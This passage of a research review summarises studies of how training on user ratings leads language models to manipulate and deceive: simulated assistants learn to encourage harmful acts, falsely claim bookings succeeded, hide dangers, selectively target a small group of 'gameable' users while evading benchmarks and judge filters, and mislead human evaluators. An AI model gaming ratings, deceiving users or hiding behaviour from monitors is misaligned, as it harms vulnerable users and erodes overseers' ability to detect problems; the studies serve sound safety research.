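3. Label the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
4. Train the assistant on the labelled replies with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then repeat with the updated assistant.

The team stopped when ratings levelled off and tested the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably choose that one.

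The assistant wrote only one reply per conversation in two of the settings and two in the others. The team also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. These results are consistent with the causal analysis, in which a single exchange is enough to create the incentive.

### What the assistant learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, the user describes a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence, and leans towards giving in. In the booking setting, the user wants a table, flight, hotel room or ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that only the assistant can see. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, and the assistant's reply affects whether they do it. Users who go ahead report enjoying it. In the politics setting, the user asks for an opinion in a way that reveals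 their own.

| Setting | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the harmful act |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 | To hide the error, often by claiming success |
| Advice on a risky act | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

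Before training, the assistant behaved acceptably except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. When one user asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine for a transplanted organ, the trained assistant replied that a single missed dose probably wouldn't make much difference.

The four settings reward influence in different ways. In booking, every user is exposed because none can see the error, much as in Lang and colleagues' hidden-failure examples. In therapy and politics, the simulated user applies fixed standards to every reply, like a frozen reward model. The assistant learns to meet those standards but does not change them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in the user.

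In the advice setting, the assistant's first reply can also affect the next rating through the user. The reply changes what the user does, the act improves their mood, and the better mood can raise the rating. A path like this creates a control incentive, and the assistant learned to use it.

Some of the behaviour spread to situations not covered in training. The assistant trained only on risky advice also learned to claim bookings it had not made, which raised its booking rating from 2.9 to 7.7. The assistant trained on politics showed no such gain in booking. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A second training algorithm gave similar results more slowly.

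### Targeting the 2% of users who reward harm

In the first therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement of harmful acts. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since many people would prefer a difficult truth. They therefore created two kinds of user. Carroll explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, that "gameable" users approve whenever the assistant validates them, while the others approve of replies that are compassionate but set boundaries. The assistant also received notes about each user, written as if from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as dependent on the therapist's advice and the others as independent.

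Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful acts when talking to them and behaved appropriately with the rest. The team tested it on two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at a cook and at his wife. Both versions had the same history and message but different character traits. In the independent version, the assistant praised him for admitting the harm and offered to look for its causes. In the gameable version, it blamed his staff and family and told him to yell at them more often.

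The ratings show why it pays to tell users apart:

| Assistant | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

If an assistant encouraged everyone's harmful plans, its rating would rise by 4.3 points with gameable users and fall by 5.4 with the others. Its average rating would therefore rise only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. An assistant that can recognise gameable users can raise its average by encouraging only their harmful plans, even if few users are gameable.

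A company watching average ratings would have little reason to worry. When 2% of users are gameable, the average rating in the table rises from about 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly 90% of the increase comes from the other users.

Because describing some users as dependent might make them too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the original descriptions. The team suggests that the word "gullible" in those descriptions may have made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both kinds of user had identical notes and opening messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with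 others. When the assistant was uncertain about a user's type, it targeted gameable users less selectively and harmed some users who would not reward it.

In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable ratings probably matters more than their share. If 2% of a million rated conversations came from gameable users, the developer would have 20,000 examples to train on. The experiments did not vary number and share separately, so this is a conjecture.

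Targeting requires information about the person who will rate the answer. An assistant usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average, but a chat product may have months of stored notes about a user. Williams and colleagues compare targeted manipulation to a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Here the trigger is the user's profile, and the behaviour can develop without an attacker planting it.

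An audience member suggested that a developer could try to identify gameable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll did not have a worked-out method for this, but pointed out that the assistant's written reasoning sometimes mentions the traits that make a user gameable.

### Why safety data and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to every round of training. The examples came from two public collections of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples taught good behaviour in general, but the user ratings still rewarded harm in particular situations.

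They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

In the therapy and politics experiments, the assistant became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that the assistant extrapolated from those that remained. If users consistently rate a slightly indulgent reply above a firm one, training can make the assistant more indulgent than any example the judge allowed. Besides removing every harmful example, the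 developer would therefore have to ensure that, among the acceptable replies, those closer to harm did not consistently earn higher ratings.

In the booking and risky advice experiments, the judge missed subtler behaviour. This happened in booking even though the team had told the judge that users could not see the error and that hiding errors was deceptive. The booking assistant stopped claiming false bookings and began to talk users out of booking. For example, one user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the hidden error, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users eventually discover a false booking, but a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the system failed. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, in which removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive to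 find another.

### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues also gave their assistants three public tests. The first measures how much an assistant's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The second measures how much the assistant's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third measures the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

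| Assistant | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The assistant that targeted 2% of users and the one that invented bookings both scored about the same as the original. The assistant trained with added safety data scored better than the original on all three tests, but most of the harm in therapy conversations remained. A developer who relied on these tests would conclude that the safety data had worked.

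The tests contain no gameable users, so they don't trigger the targeted behaviour. Williams and colleagues guess, in the discussion below their post, that adding these users' traits to the test questions would raise the scores considerably. But a developer would first have to know which traits to add, and this would be even harder for an outside tester without access to the training conversations.

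Williams and colleagues asked an assistant trained with 10% gameable users to write out its motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote openly of exploiting them. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the assistant reasoned that the doctors were wrong. The training had not involved written reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a monitor that checked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases, which is a practical reason to define manipulation without reference to intent.

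### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues show the rater a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction.

Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation and *s* the relevant facts about the world, such as which televisions have an 8K screen. EU(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect in world *s*, given the decisions that someone in state *z* will make. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

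foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs b(z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with *s* drawn from the outcome model P_W

The assistant's answer affects both values because it changes *z* and therefore what the user buys. It also affects the foresight value by changing what the user believes. If a chatbot falsely claims that a cheap television has an 8K screen, the user buys it and expects an 8K picture. The hindsight value is based on the same purchase, but the outcome model determines what the television can do. Liang and colleagues keep this model independent of the answer by not showing it the conversation.

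Their main experiment simulated an online shop with ten types of product. In each conversation, a shopper needed one particular feature and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcomes, and compared the service of two chatbots. The team trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

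They scored each purchase without using the shopper's opinion:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable

A shopper who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard algorithm for training against a reward model, while DPO trains directly on the comparisons. Hindsight here means the shopper learned only about the product they bought.

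| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Yet shoppers were almost completely satisfied when they rated the chatbot. With hindsight ratings, average utility became positive but modest, and satisfaction was much closer to it. The same pattern appeared with simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

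Training on the shop also affected answers on other subjects. On a test of detecting false statements in question answering, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training on hindsight ratings. Scores on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, changed much less. They were 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. Hindsight training therefore did little to reduce sycophancy outside the shop.

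### How people responded to the two chatbots

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each participant was assigned a feature that the product had to have, asked questions that had prepared answers, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

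| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly equal first ratings, so those ratings did not show which was better. First ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but the team found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

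This is good evidence that the misleading claims learned in simulation also mislead people. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because a language model produced all the training ratings. The participants were also shopping for a feature the researchers had assigned, so they may have cared less about the result than someone asking about their own savings would.

### What hindsight leaves open

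With hindsight, the rater doesn't have to forecast how the advice will turn out, so an answer can't raise its rating by influencing that forecast. But the rater still remembers the conversation, so praise can raise the rating by improving the rater's mood. In the earlier savings example, answers A (candid), B (candid with praise) and C (wrong and flattering) had ratings of 2, 3 and 5 without hindsight. If hindsight removed only the unwarranted confidence created by C, the ratings would be 2, 3 and 2. C would lose its lead, but B's praise would still add a point. A simulation in which the money runs out would probably spoil the rater's good mood too, and C's rating would then fall further. B's advice turns out well, so hindsight gives the rater no reason to discount its praise.

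The answer can also change the rater's standards. If the assistant persuades someone that all savings plans fall short, that person may be satisfied with a poor result. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback becomes more accurate as the rater sees more of the outcome, but they assume that, apart from random error, raters judge what they see by their true preferences. The proof therefore does not cover answers that change how people judge outcomes.

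It does show how far ahead a simulation may need to look. Suppose the rater sees *N* further steps of the outcome, each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at each step lies between r_min and r_max. The part of the outcome that the rater has not seen can then change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If each step in the savings plan is a year, γ = 0.95, and yearly benefits range from 0 to 1, the limit is 19 with no hindsight, about 18 with one year of hindsight, and about 4 with thirty years. A user who looks back after a year may still be pleased with a plan that will fail in retirement.

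A rater also learns nothing about the options they did not choose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the shopper that only the $950 model was suitable. The shopper bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but could not tell from this that the chatbot had hidden a cheaper one. The team's fuller version of hindsight includes such information, but outside a simulation it may not be available to anyone.

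The film festival example from Williams and colleagues has the same weakness. A user who rated the assistant after the festival would have noticed a false booking. But a user who had stayed at home because of the subtitles would have had no failed booking to complain about. Similarly, people who bought nothing in Liang and colleagues' study received no new information before their second rating. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings could therefore still learn to discourage users from decisions that would expose its mistakes.

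### When the outcome model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate outcome model gives the assistant no incentive to distort the predicted outcome, as long as the model's errors are independent of the assistant's answer. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter outcome model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that resulted from immediate ratings.

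Independence removes the incentive to distort the prediction, but a wrong prediction can still reward bad advice. Suppose a user who reads the candid answer saves more, while a user who reads the false answer keeps the original plan. The two decisions have these values:

| Decision | Real value, with inflation | Simulated value, without inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Save more | 2 | 1 |
| Keep the plan | −4 | 3 |

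An outcome model that always ignores inflation will lead raters to prefer the false answer, even though its mistake doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote. The mistake lowers the estimated value of one decision by 1 and raises that of the other by 7, and the assistant's answer influences which decision the user makes. The errors would cancel only if they were equal for both decisions, just as decoupling works only if the distortion is equal for every rated answer.

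Occasional mistakes do less damage. If the model includes inflation in a fraction *p* of its simulations, the average value of saving more is 1 + p and that of keeping the plan is 3 − 7p. Saving more therefore has the higher average whenever *p* is above one quarter. An outcome model can be wrong most of the time and still reward the right advice, if its errors are not too one-sided.

This may explain why the smaller model worked well in the shop, where the main question was whether a product had a certain feature. An outcome model can more easily make one-sided errors about retirement, health and relationships. Training could then lead the assistant to steer users towards the decisions that the outcome model overvalues, much as a policy exploits the errors of a frozen reward model.

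### What simulated raters cannot show

Neither experiment shows how often real users would reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues instructed the gameable users to approve of validation, so their results show only the effect of training on such ratings. They acknowledge that a booking tool does not always fail and that risky acts do not always turn out to be enjoyable. Their simulated thumbs-up also came from ranking every conversation, whereas real users choose when to click and seldom do.

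Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. Since 2% of users was enough for it to emerge, a reader only has to accept that a small minority rate this way. Repeatedly deploying such assistants to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They also point to a separate study in which training led a model to mislead paid human evaluators, and argue that users should be easier to exploit than annotators because the assistant knows more about them.

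The simulation gives good support to the claim that targeting can happen. For it to happen in a real product, some users must reward harmful answers, their messages or stored notes must distinguish them from other users, and they must give enough ratings for the model to learn from. The simulation guaranteed the first two conditions, so evidence for them has to come from real people.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shopper with 30 people, who each responded to the same ten situations from the training data. The simulated shopper chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. But with so few situations, a true agreement rate of 75% would still produce ten matches about 6% of the time. The comparison also used majority votes, which hide unusual raters. This matters because in the therapy experiment the harm came from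 learning to please just 2% of users.

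## Studies of human raters and preference data

Simulated users rate answers according to their instructions. Researchers can measure how often real people approve of convincing but wrong answers by having them rate answers to questions whose correct answers are already known.

### Raters who approved more and judged worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. Theirs was the first systematic study of the question with human evaluators, and it used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

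The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about similar questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

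Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

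| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

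These figures limit how much information an approval contains. Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if people approve right answers more often than wrong ones. Even if evaluators had approved every right answer, one approval could have multiplied the odds of correctness by at most 1/0.41, or 2.4, before training on the task-specific reward, and by at most 1/0.651, or 1.5, afterwards. For programs, the limit fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

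Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain the decline. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each case, so a few gullible people do not explain it either.

RLHF had changed the answers. Before it, the reading model sometimes cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model wrote longer, more tangled functions after RLHF, which led evaluators to rely on their own few tests. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of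 the full test set, while the program from before RLHF failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues measured false confidence, not flattery. Their evaluators had not asked the questions, had no stake in which answer was correct, and earned money for judging correctly. People who hope for a particular answer might do worse, but the experiment did not test this. The time limits also matter, because the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who worked without them. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward imitated a habit of human evaluators without using their ratings.

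The team's models trained directly on correctness, described earlier, serve as a control. They became more accurate while approval rose only slightly or fell, so it is unlikely that reinforcement learning misleads people regardless of what it rewards. The comparison also shows that approval can be a bad way to choose between training methods, since a developer who relied on it would have preferred the models that misled people to those that had become more accurate.

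### What stored preferences reward

Raters can miss errors without preferring flattery, so researchers have looked for raters' preferences in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It described each pair of answers with 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer raters chose when the other features were equal.

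The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, even after controlling for truthfulness. This is the main evidence for the common explanation that human feedback teaches assistants to agree with users.

But agreeing with a user is often correct. A user who says that inflation reduces the value of savings should hear that they are right, and a rater who rewards this answer isn't rewarding sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. The team, at Meta, graded 41,783 instances from three datasets:

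- *Chatbot Arena* contains votes by users of the website.
- *HH-RLHF* contains choices by crowdworkers, whom Anthropic asked to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
- *Community Alignment* contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries. Its designers wanted to study differences in people's values.

A language model labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one check, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. The team then counted how often the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one, and how often it was less validating.

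| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Less validating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

If one leaves out the ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The simple story about flattery predicts a broad preference of this kind, with the clearest evidence where the user is wrong. The breakdown by type of claim fits that prediction poorly:

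| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured validation much more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Some of their apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for agreement with correct claims. Of the datasets in the table, only Chatbot Arena showed its largest difference when the user was wrong. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less validating answer in such cases.

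Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. The difference was also about two percentage points in HH-RLHF, but almost zero in Community Alignment. Grading by two other language models confirmed the direction of the overall preference for validation, but grading errors could still affect differences this small.

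The data also limit the audit. In at least 80% of pairs in each dataset, either both answers wrongly agreed with the user or neither did, so these pairs can't be used to tell whether a rater would have preferred a correction to flattery.

### How a small preference grows

Even a weak average preference can matter because strong training can enlarge it. The difference of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena means that voters chose the more validating answer in at least 62% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward advantage of at least 0.48.

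That is close to the half-point advantage in the earlier example, where one round of training raised flattery from 10% of answers to 15% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the Community Alignment preference would reduce a 10% share to below 7%. These figures assume that training reaches the best possible policy, and some of the advantage may come from other qualities of the validating answers, such as length or warmth. Still, training on two datasets that differ by a few points on average could produce assistants that behave very differently towards a user who is in the wrong.

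Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a small bias grow when language models acted as judges, though they did not train models on the human preferences they audited. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasising the value and one favouring its opposite. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but some of the instructions rewarded it. Those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

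They then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judges' scores. After 10 training steps, the rate of wrong agreement was 0.3 percentage points higher in models trained to emphasise a value than in their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, by which time it was positive for all 20 values. The final rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, so the effect was modest. The team had picked values likely to produce it, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation enlarges a bias in the judge, but it can't show how much human ratings would contribute.

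A reward model may also extend a preference beyond the cases that justified it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even when users are wrong. The preference for correct agreement would then cause sycophancy even though no rater favoured flattery. The researchers suggest checking and rebalancing the data by type of claim before training.

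### One answer, two effects

Preference data show which answer people chose but not how reading it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They had first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

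In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but participants did not know this. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either took their side or did not. Participants in all three experiments then rated the reply or the assistant, and said how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

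The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed each answer on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using it again | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
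| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The same replies that earned higher ratings left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. In every experiment, sycophancy changed how right people felt more than it changed their ratings. A developer who saw only the ratings would have noticed a preference of about half a point in the live chats, but not the larger effect on what users believed about their own conduct.

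In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from endorsement. Warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so a friendlier tone did not explain the effect on their judgement. Removing praise and cheerfulness from an answer, as an editor might do under the approach discussed earlier, would leave this kind of influence in place.

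The experiments do not show how much of the higher rating came from participants feeling that they were right. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned the reply, which changed both the feeling and the rating, but they could not assign the feeling separately, so the recanting witness problem arises again, this time with real people. Some participants may have rated the reply highly because it made them feel justified, and others because they thought it was a fair assessment.

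The choice of comparison also affects the result. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one assistant in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may have marked the second assistant down for harshness as much as they marked the first one up for flattery. The researchers left out a neutral assistant because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so they cannot show how much each assistant influenced people. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the disapproving assistant may sometimes have been the one that misjudged the situation.

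### Where approval stops rising

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made the less agreeable assistant more polite. They created four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, the mildly sycophantic version to be supportive, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. They gave the baseline no instructions about its manner.

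The baseline was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it finished with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the objective version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four assistants. They rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four assistants to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between assistants.

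So instructions to be polite did not close the gap. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it. They also measured accuracy on benchmarks but satisfaction in discussions of opinion, so their participants were not choosing between a true answer and a false one. People who talked to the objective version became less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. On a contested policy, this might mean the conversation was useful, but it may also be part of why people rated the objective version lower.

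Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making an assistant more sycophantic than usual can slightly lower its ratings. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Among arguments for or against the participant's leaning, 62% of the ordinary assistant's supported it, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic assistant's.

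Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, although the evidence for this last difference was weak. The effects are tiny, but they go against the idea that people always reward more flattery. The question about a later task is a better measure of preference than a rating alone, because the researchers acted on the answer for some participants.

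The decisions themselves suggest that slanted advice can still inform people. The ordinary assistant mostly supported a person's first inclination, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that such an assistant would push people further toward their first inclination. The more sycophantic assistant produced no significant change in either direction compared with no advice. The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but do not discount more when an assistant flatters more than usual.

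This explanation matters for judging how much of a rating reflects the assistant's influence on the rater. If people fully discounted flattery, developers would have little need to correct the ratings. But if the discount is based only on past experience, an assistant can gain influence by flattering users more than they expect. People might also discount flattery less in personal matters. Researchers set most of these tasks, while Cheng and colleagues asked about quarrels in which people had their own conduct to defend.

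These experiments are consistent with approval rising as an assistant becomes more agreeable, then levelling off. Users give lower ratings to assistants that openly disagree with them and higher ratings to models as agreeable as current ones, while further flattery leaves ratings unchanged or lowers them slightly. Training on average ratings would then tend to make a blunt assistant more agreeable, but would be unlikely to push it far beyond current levels. However, averages can hide the users who do want more flattery. In the simulated therapy experiment, an assistant learned to exploit 2% of users while its ratings from the rest also rose.

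### Who rates, and what they are asked

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people rating answers to their own questions favour agreement more than independent raters do. The Chatbot Arena figures offer some support. Its voters, who usually judge answers to their own prompts, preferred validation of invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were playing the part of the user.

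The two groups hardly differed on other claims. For valid factual claims, the preference for validation was 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena and 14.5 in HH-RLHF, and for contested claims about the nature of AI it was 12.1 and 11.1. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the overall preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions matter too, since a Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more about values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of being the asker.

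The *Science* experiments may suggest the opposite. Sycophancy raised quality ratings less among people discussing their own conflicts (0.46) than among people who imagined being in someone else's (0.64 and 0.90). But the tasks also differed, since those who imagined a conflict read one prepared reply about a case in which the forum had found them at fault, while the others had a long conversation about a more ambiguous case. A cleaner test would show the same pair of answers to the person who asked and to someone with no stake, and compare their choices.

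Developers could also change what they ask raters. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has judges score a chatbot's behaviour on eight items about sycophancy, whereas an ordinary rating records only whether someone liked the answer. This could help when the judges are independent, but the person being flattered may not recognise the flattery. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants in the live chats described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the other assistant.

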